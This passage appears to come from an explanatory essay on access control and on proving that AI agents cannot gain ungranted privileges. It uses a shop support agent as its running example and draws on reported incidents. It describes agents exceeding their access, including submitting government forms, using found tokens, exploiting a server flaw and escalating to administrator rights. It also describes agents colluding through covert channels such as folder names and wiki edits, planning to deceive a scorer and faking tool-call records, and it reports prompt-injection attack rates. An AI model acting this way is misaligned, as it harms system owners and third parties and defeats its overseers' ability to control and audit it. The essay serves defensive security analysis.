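| | Ticket | This customer's order record | Other order records | Refund account | Replies |
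|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | read | read | – | pay up to $50 per order | send |
| Clerk | read | read | read | pay any amount | send |
| Customer who wrote the ticket | write | read, add a delivery note | – | – | receive |
| Payment service | – | read | read | pay any amount | – |

The matrix contains facts that a list of the agent's tools would leave out. It shows that the payment service can pay any amount, so the agent's limit depends on that service's checks. It also includes the customer's delivery note, where an attacker could insert instructions.

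"This customer" in the agent's row is a different person on every ticket, so the row changes 10,000 times a day. An engineer in a hurry might instead give the record tool a single credential that opens every order. The software then allows more access than the matrix above, and only the agent's instructions stop the agent from opening other customers' records.

When the written matrix and the credential disagree, the shop should count the written matrix as the grant. Otherwise an engineer's mistake would enlarge the grant, and the agent could never exceed it. Let G be the set of rights the shop has granted the agent in writing, and X the set of rights the agent can exercise, directly or through other programs and people. The non-acquisition claim is then

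X ⊆ G,

which means that every right in X is also in G. With the single credential, X includes reading a stranger's order, so the claim is false before any attacker turns up.

### Permission and authority

The computer scientist Mark Miller separates permission from authority in his 2006 dissertation, *Robust Composition*. A program's permissions are the rights it holds directly, while its authority is everything it can cause to happen, including what other programs do in response to it. If the shop's accounting software issues a voucher whenever the agent's reply contains certain words, the agent has the authority to issue vouchers without having permission to.

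It is a fault for an agent's authority to exceed its permissions only if nobody granted the extra authority. The agent has no permission to change a bank's ledger, but every refund does so through the payment service, as the shop intends. The cells in the agent's row should therefore describe outcomes, such as "pay up to $50 per order", as well as the programs the agent may call.

An engineer can estimate authority by following the connections in the matrix. The agent can send requests to the payment service, which is permitted to pay any amount, so from this alone the agent's authority might extend to the whole refund account. Miller contrasts such bounds with tighter ones that also account for how the programs behave. Including the payment service's own limit lowers the bound to $50 per order, but the bound then depends on code that is not shown in the agent's row.

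The same applies to people. If the agent summarizes difficult cases for a busy clerk who pays whatever the summary recommends, the agent has authority over refunds of any size. It loses most of that authority if the clerk reads the customer's ticket before paying, even though the matrix hasn't changed.

### Least privilege and ambient authority

The principle of least privilege comes from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It holds that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. If N is the set of rights the task needs, least privilege requires the set of granted rights, G, to contain nothing outside N. An agent can satisfy the non-acquisition claim and still violate this principle if its owner granted it too much.

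An agent may use permissions that its task doesn't require. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) gave an agent running on GPT-5.1 five tools, including one for reading files, one for writing them and one for running any shell command. On a task that needed only the file tools, the agent did something outside the task's scope, such as using the shell, in four of ten runs. The remedy was to remove the shell from the list of allowed tools.

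Least privilege is harder to apply when nobody knows in advance what access a task will need. A shop handling customer tickets knows that an ordinary ticket needs at most one order record and one refund. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant learns what a task needs only when the user types it, so it tends to grant the assistant enough access for anything the user might ask.

Ambient authority consists of rights that a program can use merely because of where it runs or whose account it runs under, without anyone having decided that it should have them. In one of Goel's examples, an agent works in a container (a packaged environment for running software) that holds credentials for Amazon's cloud storage. Any command the agent runs can use those credentials, even if its task is to read code written by strangers.

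Goel also tested this with secrets stored in the environment, and the agent accessed them in all ten runs. That result supports a rate of at least 74% in that scenario, with 95% confidence. Goel built the scenario to illustrate the risk, so the result is weak evidence of how often agents do the same in ordinary use. Still, it suggests that developers should not rely on an agent to leave such credentials alone.

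The Unix command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two file names, and the program opens the files using all the rights of the user who ran it. It could also open any other file the user owns. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell instead opens the two files and passes them to the program, which could copy the contents with no other rights. Researchers call a right passed this way a capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and permits its use. The word here does not refer to what a model is able to do.

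Granting narrow rights matters more when one agent passes work to another. The support agent might send tickets in Portuguese to a translating agent. If it also passes on its own credential, the translator can issue refunds. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) simulated 2,000 such handovers in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised second agent could perform all 8,100 if it had received the full credential, but an average of only 1.5 if the credential had been narrowed to its task. This result follows almost directly from how they built the simulation, but it shows why a narrow credential limits what a compromised agent can do, however large the surrounding system is. Dantuluri and Sundi both work for VotalAI, which sells access control for agents.

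### The confused deputy

The programmer Norm Hardy described the best-known failure of ambient authority in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A company offered its users a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and where the company also stored its billing file. Users could name the file in which the compiler saved debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records with the output.

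The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. The compiler had one set of rights from each of the two parties it was acting for, and the request didn't indicate which to use. If users had to hand over an open file, as in the `cat` example, the user could not have supplied the billing file.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, provide notation in which this is easy to state. They draw a graph whose set of arrows, R, records who may access or influence what. User A has an arrow to A's calendar but none to B's, and the agent has arrows of its own. A deputy problem can arise over a resource r when

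(user, r) ∉ R and (agent, r) ∈ R,

and the agent acts on r because the user asked. At the shop, r could be a neighbour's order. A customer types an order number one digit away from her own and asks where the parcel is. If the agent's credential opens every record, it can tell her.

But an ordinary refund meets the same condition. A customer has no right to draw on the refund account, but the agent does, and it pays because she asked. The formula therefore covers every deputy, including those doing their job properly. The broken lamp differs from the neighbour's parcel because the owner authorized the agent to pay for broken lamps at customers' request, but never authorized it to give out strangers' orders.

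Siu and colleagues deal with this by making security depend on context: who gave the instruction, what the user's task is, whether the action serves that task, and whether information stays within its permitted boundaries. They concede that software can only infer, from the workings of a neural network, which piece of text led a model to act.

An agent can be the deputy or use one, and the difference matters for the safety case. When planted text gets the support agent to send a fraudster's link, the agent is the deputy. The attacker gains authority, while the agent only uses its granted right to send replies, so the harm belongs under premise 4. When the agent gets the payment service to pay more than the limit, the payment service is the deputy and the agent has exercised a right outside G. Dantuluri and Sundi also list the confused deputy and privilege escalation as separate threats, but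 their escalation is broader than privilege acquisition because it includes using any permission the task doesn't require, even if it was granted.

### Which tools, and whose data

Mellafe Zuvic (2026) argues in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that restricting an agent to four tools only partly controls what it can reach. For example, a shop may allow its agent to call a tool named `read_order`, but the model chooses the order number. Checking that the tool is on the list and that the number has the right form does not establish that the order belongs to the customer who wrote the ticket.

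Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three software toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools or actions to offer. By default, none checked whether a particular call, with its account, customer or amount, was authorized before carrying it out. Developers can add such a check themselves, so this finding about defaults does not prove that any given product is unsafe.

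To demonstrate the gap, he set up a mock shop in LangChain with a tool for changing the account that receives the shop's income. He then supplied a fixed request to switch to an attacker's account, of the kind a manipulated model might generate. LangChain carried it out. When he put a check in front of the tool, with a list of approved accounts that the model could not alter, the check blocked the same request.

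How often a model makes such a request depends on the model and on the attacker's wording. In a related test of 27 models, planted text presented an unauthorized action as a necessary step in the user's task. The 15 flagship models attempted the action 18.9% of the time on average, and the 12 cheaper models attempted it 60.3% of the time. A shop with 10,000 tickets a day would be tempted to use a cheaper model. Presenting the action as a necessary step instead of a crude command raised Mistral Large's rate from 2.7% to 45.9%. However, these were attempts in a sandbox, and some models in both groups were far from the average.

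Mellafe Zuvic works alone and was promoting his own remedy, but Dantuluri and Sundi reached a similar conclusion about a partly different set of software. They ran a test in LangGraph, inspected the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none of the three limited an agent's authority by default. The Model Context Protocol did better because it ties each login token to a particular server, but it cannot narrow the rights that one agent passes to another.

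A fixed list of approved accounts would not be enough for `read_order`, because each ticket should give the agent access only to the sender's orders. The shop has to identify those orders before the model reads anything, and take the sender's identity from a login. If it relied on an email address typed in the ticket, a fraudster could choose whose records the agent could read.

### Five routes to more than was meant

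An agent can end up with more than its owner meant in several ways, and not all of them break the non-acquisition claim:

| Route | Example at the shop | Acquisition? |
|---|---|---|
| Over-broad grant | The owner writes "may read order records" and forgets to say whose | No, because she granted it |
| Found credential | An error message contains a staff key | Yes |
| Another program or person acts for the agent | A clerk pays $80 because the agent reported a manager's approval that never came | Yes |
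| Software flaw | Two refunds arrive at once and the payment service pays both | Yes |
| Sequence of permitted calls | The agent pays $40 twice for one coffee grinder | It depends on what the owner wrote |

An agent that finds a key may be able to use it without having the right to. The payment service accepts a staff key from anyone who presents it, but the manager issued the key to a clerk. Goel notes that keys can reach an agent indirectly, for example when a failed job writes them into a log that the agent reads. The agent then holds a privilege that nobody granted, even if it never uses the key. The shop can test for this by placing a worthless key in its error messages and searching the agent's context for it.

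The agent's false report to the clerk is an acquisition because the clerk only did the typing. If the agent had reported the facts correctly and the clerk had decided to be generous, the clerk would have been exercising his own right. Real cases will fall between these two. In the British tests in July, for instance, an agent invented several people to press a maintainer into accepting its code.

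The software meant to enforce the grant can also have flaws. An early version of Mellafe Zuvic's check compared each payment with a ceiling, but it let through the special value NaN ("not a number") because computers evaluate "NaN is greater than 50" as false. He found the error through testing, and the corrected version accepts only an ordinary number within the permitted range.

The coffee grinder is the hardest case to classify. Some security writers use the term "semantic privilege escalation" when each of an agent's calls is within its permissions but nobody authorized the combined effect. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists harm from combinations of authorized actions among the properties that distinguish attacks on agents from attacks on plain language models.

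Whether the two $40 refunds are an acquisition depends on what the owner wrote down. If she granted "refunds of up to $50", each refund was within the grant, and she wrote the grant badly. If she granted "up to $50 per order" and the payment service checked only one refund at a time, the agent used a power she had withheld when it refunded $80 on one order. The agent did the same thing in both cases, but in the first the owner has to rewrite the rule, and in the second an engineer has to make the software enforce it.

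Using the written grant to decide which harmful sequences count as acquisitions avoids two problems. Counting every harmful sequence would be simpler, but the non-acquisition claim would then cover nearly everything that can go wrong, and the shop could not support it. If none counted, the shop could report that its agent had stayed within its rights while paying out $80. The test does require the owner to think about combinations when she writes the grant.

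An access matrix gives the owner limited help in controlling where information goes. It has a cell for reading an order record and another for sending a reply, but none for moving a delivery address from the record into the reply. The owner has to add that rule separately, unless she uses mandatory access control, in which the system labels information and restricts where it may flow.

### The cases Anthropic reported in October

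An agent acting on an outside website needs permission from the website's owner and authorization from the person or company it works for. For example, a courier's website may let anyone with a tracking number redirect a parcel. If a shop's agent redirects one without the shop's authorization, the agent has acquired a privilege, even though the courier's software worked as intended.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes real cases that can be used to test these distinctions. In the simplest, an unreleased model submitted a government form when the practice copy of the form failed. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* adds that this happened several times in the same evaluation. The agency could have allowed test submissions, and Anthropic could have authorized the model to make them, but neither did. The public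 form accepts entries from anyone, so the model submitted it without finding a credential or exploiting a flaw, but nobody had given it the right to do so.

That classification does not depend on intent. According to Search Engine Journal, evaluators told another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to stop before the final step of a form. It submitted the form several times by mistake because it expected another confirmation page. The same model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide while making up example tasks. Its instructions prohibited steps such as logging in but did not mention forms. That omission did not authorize the model to submit the tip, and Anthropic could not have authorized it because the company had no right to send false tips itself.

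It is harder to judge whether a model has permission to use access tokens it finds. In one evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 had to work out where a photograph was taken. It planned to use a local government's property map, but its tools limited its ability to click through web pages. It found access tokens in a settings file that the site sends to browsers, and used them to query the map's server directly. The local government had given those tokens to every visitor, but presumably to make the map work, not to let visitors bypass it. The limit on clicking might have been a rule set by Anthropic or just a shortcoming of the tool. Models that used link-shortening services to get around a length limit in their fetch tools more clearly lacked permission, because Anthropic had set that limit to block attacks and nobody had lifted it.

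The most disputed case involves a token that a state agency's website gave to any visitor. An Anthropic researcher was using Claude for a statistics project. The model found from an archived copy of the site that its dashboard issued tokens. Without being told to, it requested one and retrieved figures that Anthropic described as normally available for a fee. CBS News' *Anthropic AI bot accessed public Georgia voter data, officials say* identifies the state as Georgia and the figures as aggregate voter statistics, not records of individual voters. Outlook India's *Claude AI, Georgia Voter Data and the 2026 US Midterms Paywall Dispute* (2026) reports that Georgia's Secretary of State's office gave a different account on 26 October, saying Anthropic had confirmed that the model bypassed no paywall and that the data was on the state's free public hub.

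Only Georgia could grant access to the data. If Georgia's account is right, it had already granted access to everyone, and the model acquired nothing from the state. Fetching free public figures is also a natural part of a project that needs them, though one could still ask whether the researcher had authorized the request. If Anthropic's first description is right, the state was selling the same figures that its website's token gave access to. Giving every visitor a token is good evidence that visitors may use the dashboard, but much weaker evidence that they may take for free what the state sells. In that case, the model probably exercised a right that the state had reserved for paying customers.

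When access depends on terms of use, the agent also needs the user's authorization to accept them. Suppose a researcher asks an agent for hospital statistics, and the hospital releases them to anyone who accepts a data-use agreement promising not to republish them. The agent ticks the box on the researcher's behalf. Only the researcher could make that promise or authorize someone else to make it. If he did neither, the agent obtained the data without meeting the hospital's condition. If he had told the agent to accept any standard terms, it would have had permission from both him and the hospital.

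A clearer case involved a university's public analysis tool, which returned an error to Claude Mythos Preview. The model found a script on the server that would send back any file, including the script's own code. It then found a flaw in that code that let it run commands on the server. It used the flaw to finish its calculations, although the university had offered the public only the analysis tool and not control of the server.

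In *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Ghaffary quotes a White House statement about "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Anthropic emphasized that the cases had minimal real-world effect. They can both be right, since unauthorized use can do little harm. But "fraudulent" implies an intention to deceive, which makes it an odd word for a model that pressed "submit" because it expected one more page.

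## Why it is hard to prove that an agent cannot gain privileges

An access matrix for the university's server would have correctly shown that the university let the public run the analysis tool and nothing more, yet Claude Mythos Preview was soon running its own commands there. To prove the non-acquisition claim, a developer has to show that no series of actions leads from the rights an agent holds today to a right that nobody granted. No general method can settle this for every system. Where a proof is possible, it applies only if the real software behaves like the developer's model of it.

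### The claim over time

The earlier version of the claim, X ⊆ G, compares the rights an agent can exercise with the rights the shop granted. Rights change while a system runs, because a clerk may share a record or an engineer may issue a new key, so X has to include whatever the agent could come to hold later. Let Q₀ be the state of the access matrix when the shop connects the agent, and write Q₀ →* Q if some sequence of actions, by anyone in the system, turns Q₀ into Q. The claim is then

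A_Q[agent, o] ⊆ G[o] for every object o and every state Q with Q₀ →* Q.

Here A_Q[agent, o] is the agent's cell for object o in state Q, and G[o] is the set of rights over o that the shop granted in writing. The claim is that no reachable sequence of actions puts an ungranted right into the agent's row. It covers all such sequences, but a red-team test follows one at a time.

To reason about all sequences of actions, the shop needs an exact list of what each action can do. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a system as a set of commands. Each command checks that certain rights are present in the matrix, then enters or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects or objects. One of the shop's commands might be "if the clerk owns the record, enter *read* into the agent's cell for that record".

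In their terms, a state is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands can add that right to a cell that lacked it. Even a right that appears for only an instant counts, because a program could copy a file in that time. If the support agent held a staff credential for one second before a clean-up program removed it, the claim would be false.

By this definition nearly every useful system is unsafe, because owners share rights on purpose. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest first removing from the matrix everyone the owner trusts not to pass the right on. The shop would remove the manager, who could let the agent issue unlimited refunds but is trusted not to, and then check whether the agent could gain that right without her.

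### Why no algorithm settles every case

A computer could look for a way for the agent to gain a given right by trying every single command, then every sequence of two commands, then three, and so on. If a sequence that works exists, the search will eventually find it. If none exists and the system can keep creating new objects, the search may run forever, and nobody watching it could tell whether a longer sequence would work.

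Harrison and colleagues proved that no cleverer algorithm avoids this problem in every case. Their proof uses Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Such a machine reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time, by following a fixed table of rules. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever enter a chosen final state. The proof builds an access-control system that imitates the machine:

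| Turing machine | Access-control system |
|---|---|
| A cell of the tape | A subject |
| The order of the cells | Each subject owns the next one |
| The symbol in a cell | A right that the subject holds over itself |
| The machine's state and its position on the tape | One more right, held only by the subject at that position |
| A move | A command that checks for these rights and replaces them |
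| A move onto unused tape | A command that also creates a new subject |

The right that represents the final state appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could decide for every access-control system whether a right can leak could therefore also decide for every Turing machine whether it reaches its final state. No algorithm can do this, so the leak problem is what computer scientists call undecidable.

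The construction's commands check a few rights, change a few others and sometimes create a new subject. Many real systems can do all of this, even though nobody would build a shop whose rights only stand for symbols on a tape. *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of lecture slides from Purdue University, lists the problem as undecidable even for systems in which rights can be added but never deleted. There is also a single fixed system for which no algorithm gives the correct answer for every starting state.

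### What the theorem leaves open

A particular system can still be safe despite the theorem, and it may be possible to prove it. Harrison and colleagues wrote that the theorem "should not dampen the spirits" of people who verify operating systems, because they can work on individual or restricted cases. Suppose that no command in the shop's system can write anything into the agent's row. The row starts within the grant and no command changes it, so it stays within the grant however many commands anyone runs, which proves that this system is safe.

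Algorithms also exist for some whole classes of system. In one class, each command makes only a single change to the matrix. Harrison and colleagues calculated that the shortest route to a leak then has at most

g × (s + 1) × (o + 1) + 1

commands before the one that leaks, where g is the number of kinds of right, s the number of subjects and o the number of objects. The shop's matrix has seven kinds of right, four subjects and nine objects (subjects count as objects too), which gives 7 × 5 × 10 + 1 = 351. A search could stop there and report that the right is safe.

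This class is too narrow to be much use. Even a simple model of the Unix operating system falls outside it, because creating a file and making somebody its owner already takes two changes. Part of the proof also wrongly assumed that deleting rights never matters in such systems, a mistake that apparently nobody had reported until Tripunitara and Li did in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. They supplied a corrected proof, so the class is still decidable, though the figure of 351 may need a small adjustment. A safety case that relies on a proof should name the people who checked it.

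Another decidable class consists of systems that cannot create anything new. Every real computer has limited memory, so an answer is possible in principle for real computers too, but it isn't practical to compute because the number of possible states is enormous. The shop's small matrix has 4 × 9 × 7 = 252 places where a right could be present or absent, which allows 2²⁵², or about 7 × 10⁷⁵, different matrices. Harrison and colleagues showed that the worst cases in this class are so hard that any algorithm would probably need exponential time.

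### Following rights through a graph

A more practical approach is to restrict how rights can move. According to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a computer security textbook, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system, also in 1976, whose security can be decided in time proportional to its size. Lipton and Snyder developed this approach, now known as the take-grant model, in a paper the following year.

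The model is a graph. Each point is a subject or an object, and an arrow from one point to another carries the rights that the first holds over the second. Besides ordinary rights such as reading and paying, there are two special ones:

- **Take:** if x may take from y, then x can acquire any right that y holds.
- **Grant:** if x may grant to y, then x can give y any right that x holds.

A subject can also create new points and give up its own rights, but rights move in no other way.

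Suppose the shop has a workflow account that pays approved refunds every night. An engineer lets the support agent fetch this account's key, so that the agent can start the job early when a customer is waiting. The graph now contains

support agent —take→ workflow account —pay any amount→ refund account.

One use of the take rule produces

support agent —pay any amount→ refund account.

The shop authorized the agent to issue refunds of only up to $50 per order, so the non-acquisition claim is false. A reviewer who checked each row of the original matrix separately would not have seen the problem, because the agent's row contained no right to pay more than $50, and the workflow account needs the right to pay unlimited amounts to do its job.

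If every point is a subject that can act, a simple test covers all sequences. The agent can obtain a right if a chain of take and grant arrows connects it to a subject that holds that right. A program can check this by starting at the agent and following each arrow once. For a company with 1,000 accounts and 10,000 arrows, that takes about 11,000 steps, which a laptop finishes almost instantly.

The arrows in the chain can point in either direction. Suppose the workflow account may take rights from the agent, but the agent may not take rights from the account. The agent can create a shared folder that it may put rights into and take rights out of. The workflow account takes the agent's right to put rights into the folder and uses it to deposit its own payment right. The agent then takes the payment right out of the folder.

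This works only if the workflow account cooperates, and a program that only pays approved refunds would not. The test finds what the agent could obtain if every other subject helped it, so a clean result is strong evidence about the graph, but a bad result may be a false alarm. The shop would have to decide for each bad result whether the other party would really hand over its rights.

### The July incident

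These results concern a model of a system. They apply to a real system only if its software enforces the matrix, the matrix lists every channel, the agent can't build tools that the matrix omits, and other agents and people don't lend it their rights. At OpenAI in the summer of 2026, none of these conditions held.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), each agent worked in a container without direct internet access and could install software from an internal package server. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds that OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another completely. The two reports allow a comparison of what the agents were supposed to have with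 what they gained by 19 July:

| System | Granted | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| Package server | Installing software with a shared credential | Administrator rights, on three separate occasions |
| Internet | No direct access | Access through the package server |
| Other agents | No contact | A message board with more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Hugging Face | Nothing | Commands run on 41 production workers; four private code repositories; administrator-level access to a group of servers |
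| OpenAI's research infrastructure | A container to work in | Full control of an underlying machine and its cluster; access to 956 stored secrets |

About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of the trouble began with the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no model has ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that couldn't solve their task looked for a way to cheat, and while doing so they noticed traces of other agents on the package server, as one wrote in its reasoning ("We've found other agents!").

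Roughly 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the secret strings that counted as proof of success. METR believes they could have submitted these strings and received full marks. But the agents assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any string obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not set up such a scorer, but hundreds of agents worked for days on ways to deceive it, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

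The agents divided up the work. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and agents that received assignments often passed parts on to others. Some agents that were low on computing budget agreed to risk failing their own tasks to run an experiment for the rest. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time.

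METR's account also has weaknesses. METR's three investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. METR noticed no lies in the agents' work but was not confident that it would have detected any.

### When the software does not enforce the matrix

The shared credential allowed agents to install packages. On 26 June, agents found a previously unknown flaw in the package server that let them turn this credential into an administrator credential. Even a correct proof about OpenAI's access rules would not have prevented this, because the server didn't follow them.

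OpenAI repaired the server and brought a rebuilt copy online early on 6 July. Less than 47 hours later, agents used the same kind of server to reach the public internet again, and they later found more unknown flaws in it. A repair removes one way of breaking the rules but gives little information about how many others remain.

To prove that software enforces a matrix, engineers would have to prove that its code follows the rules and that the operating system and hardware run the code correctly. The shop can't do this for the payment service, which contains software the shop didn't write. It can only test the service and keep it up to date. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents also exploited an operating-system flaw that had recently become public, so an organization that takes a few weeks to install updates may already be too slow.

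An incorrect setting can have the same effect as a flaw in the code. A configuration fault gave limited internet access to the model in training that contacted an outside chatbot in September. OpenAI's technical report had warned about this kind of failure less than a month earlier, explaining that production environments change rapidly and that gaps arise through human error or through several changes that seem unrelated. Establishing a security guarantee once is therefore not enough. If the shop proves on Monday that its agent can't reach the staff system, an engineer who opens a network connection on Tuesday removes a premise of the proof, probably without knowing that the proof exists.

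### Channels that nobody listed

In 1973, Butler Lampson, who introduced the access matrix, described another difficulty, called the confinement problem. This is the problem of letting a program work on someone's data while being sure that it will not pass the data to anyone else. Blocking files and messages is not enough, because the program might hide information in the bill it sends for its services. It could also slow the computer down in a pattern that another program can measure. Channels of this last kind, which nobody intended for communication, are called covert channels.

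Although confinement concerns information and the claim that an agent cannot gain privileges concerns rights, a channel that carries text can also transfer rights, because the text can include a password or key.

Copies of the support agent could communicate without any messaging tool. If the order record lists past refunds, one copy could refund $38.01 for the lamp instead of $38.00, and the next copy to read the order would see the extra cent. There are 5,000 possible amounts from one cent to $50, so each refund could carry about 12 bits of information (log₂ 5,000 ≈ 12.3), enough to pick one word from a list of 4,096. This would be a slow and expensive way to pass on a credential, but it wouldn't appear in an access matrix that lists only "pay up to $50 per order".

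OpenAI's agents had a much better channel. They wrote messages in the names of folders they created on the package server. METR found that this required only the permissions needed to install packages. The first message board, which agents built in May, didn't depend on a software flaw either. An agent that needed a missing file left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began to add their own. The agents were able to communicate even though the server enforced its rules on who could write to it.

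OpenAI wiped that board when it rebuilt the server in July, but agents set up new ones within days. They also exchanged files through outside services. Closing one channel does little if the agents still share any system where one can make a change that another can see.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes another case, which became public in September. Agents on a web research test, whose internet access was supposed to be under control, exchanged thousands of messages for weeks by editing public wikis. The Next Web's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting* explains that OpenAI had blocked the type of request that normally sends content to a website. However, some old wikis accept edits through the type of request that normally only fetches a page.

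An agent that "may read web pages" can sometimes do more than receive information, because whether a request changes anything depends on the website that receives it. OpenAI could have enforced its rule perfectly and still missed this channel. No automated system caught the messages. A moderator noticed some of them, and four outside researchers later found more by asking what an agent in this position would need. They looked for sites that were easy to reach, required no account and had no bot filter, and they asked a language model to name suitable software. The shop could use the same method to look for channels missing from its own matrix.

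### Tools that the agent builds

The shop's list of commands has four entries because its agent has four tools. If the shop added a code runner, the list would include every program the agent could write. An engineer can review an existing tool before connecting it, but can't review programs the agent hasn't written yet.

In July, agents wrote a program that ran on Hugging Face's machines and regularly collected new instructions, so that they could control many machines at once. They also added scripts to OpenAI's package server, which then ran their commands. To reach information they couldn't request directly, they combined ordinary public web services in ways the services' owners had not expected. An inventory of the agents' tools taken on the first day would have included none of these.

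Some of the new tools affected the evidence itself. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined, an agent made one tool call appear in the record while a different command ran. The examples were obvious, small-scale tests, and the agents were trying to fool an imagined scorer, not human investigators. But a developer who wants to show that an agent never used a privilege it hadn't been granted would normally point to the agent's log of tool calls. If the agent can change what goes into the log, a clean log is much weaker evidence.

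The support agent can't write programs, so the shop can defend this premise much more easily than OpenAI can. The shop would still have to check that no other software treats the agent's text as instructions, as the accounting program does when it issues vouchers in response to certain phrases.

### Rights on loan

The take-grant test assumes that everyone cooperates with the agent. The July incident suggests that this assumption is more realistic than it sounds, even though a shop would probably object that its clerks and other programs have no reason to cooperate.

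Some people gave agents their access rights by accident. On 10 July, one of OpenAI's agents found a public dataset containing 14 working credentials that Hugging Face had issued to its users. The agent posted them on the message board, and any agent that read the board could then use them.

The agents freely lent their rights. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began joined in. They recognized that the attack was outside their assignments, but METR found that they believed it would be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help one another. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate when given a tool for it, and believes this training carried over to situations without one.

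A calculation shows how much sharing matters. Suppose that each agent independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a useful credential. If 1,200 agents are isolated, each still has only a 0.1% chance of holding one. If they share what they find, the chance that all of them can use a credential is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%.

A test of one agent by itself would support the figure of 0.1% and miss the 70%.

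An agent can pass privileges to other agents even after it has stopped running. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to make themselves administrators again. The original theft was not part of their run, so a safety case covering only that run would not have included this route. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. If the shop finds that one copy of its agent has obtained a staff key, it has to replace the key and search everything that copy could write to, because switching off the copy doesn't remove what it left behind.

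People also helped by not intervening. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such signs that the company missed or did not act on. People at OpenAI knew for weeks that isolation had failed, but the information did not reach the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

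### The agent's skill

The formal claim covers every sequence of actions, so a proof of it holds for any agent, however skilled, as long as the premises are true. But one premise is that the package server has no flaws, and nobody can show that. A developer can at most show that the server has no flaw that this agent is likely to find, which depends on how skilled the agent is.

In the July incident, an agent running on Sol got into one of Hugging Face's machines with a method that another agent had already used. Hugging Face's controls blocked it when it tried to read more of the surrounding system. The same controls did not stop agents running on the internal research model, and these agents got much further into the company's systems. This isn't a fair comparison of the two models, because far more agents ran on the research model.

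An agent's skill also depends on how long it may work. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the message board. The shop's agent might never find a route to the staff credential with 20 tool calls per ticket. If an engineer raised the limit to 2,000, it might find one, even though the access matrix had not changed.

A developer can also make the agent less inclined to look. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the harness and instructions of its commercial products. This is a large improvement in how the agents tend to behave, but it does not limit what they can do. If the same factor had applied to all 1,200 agents on the board, about a dozen might still have tried, and one is enough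 to find a credential and share it. The finding supports the shop's fourth premise, that the agent seldom acts harmfully, more than its third.

The premises can also fail together. Control of the package server gave the agents access to the internet and a place to run their own scripts and store stolen keys, so one flaw weakened the argument for all four conditions. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each security objective because it assumes a model may defeat any one of them.

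The most that the shop can prove is an implication:

An agent cannot exercise privileges beyond those it was granted if the software enforces the access matrix, the matrix lists every channel, the agent builds no new tools, and nobody lends it rights. A proof that relies on this argument has to establish all four conditions.

A mathematical proof can show that an agent cannot gain privileges if certain conditions hold. The shop has to support those conditions with tests, inspections and monitoring, each of which covers a particular agent at a particular time. If the shop replaces its model with a stronger one, the proof remains valid, but the 500 tests of the refund limit provide little evidence about what the new model might find if it searched the payment service for a flaw.

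## Designs that allow part of the claim to be proved

The shop cannot predict every request its model might generate, but it can control what happens to those requests. In each of the designs below, a small program outside the model acts as a gate that every tool call must pass. Security engineers call such a program a reference monitor. The agent must not be able to alter it, and it should be simple enough for someone to check in full. What the shop then has to prove is:

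For every request r that the model could generate, if r runs, then r is permitted.

The statement does not depend on the model's training or on what the model has just read. It holds even if an attacker controls the model, and it still holds when the shop changes models.

Researchers have tested all four kinds of design on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks that simulate office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. It also includes attack tests, which insert instructions into the data that the agent reads.

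### One credential per ticket

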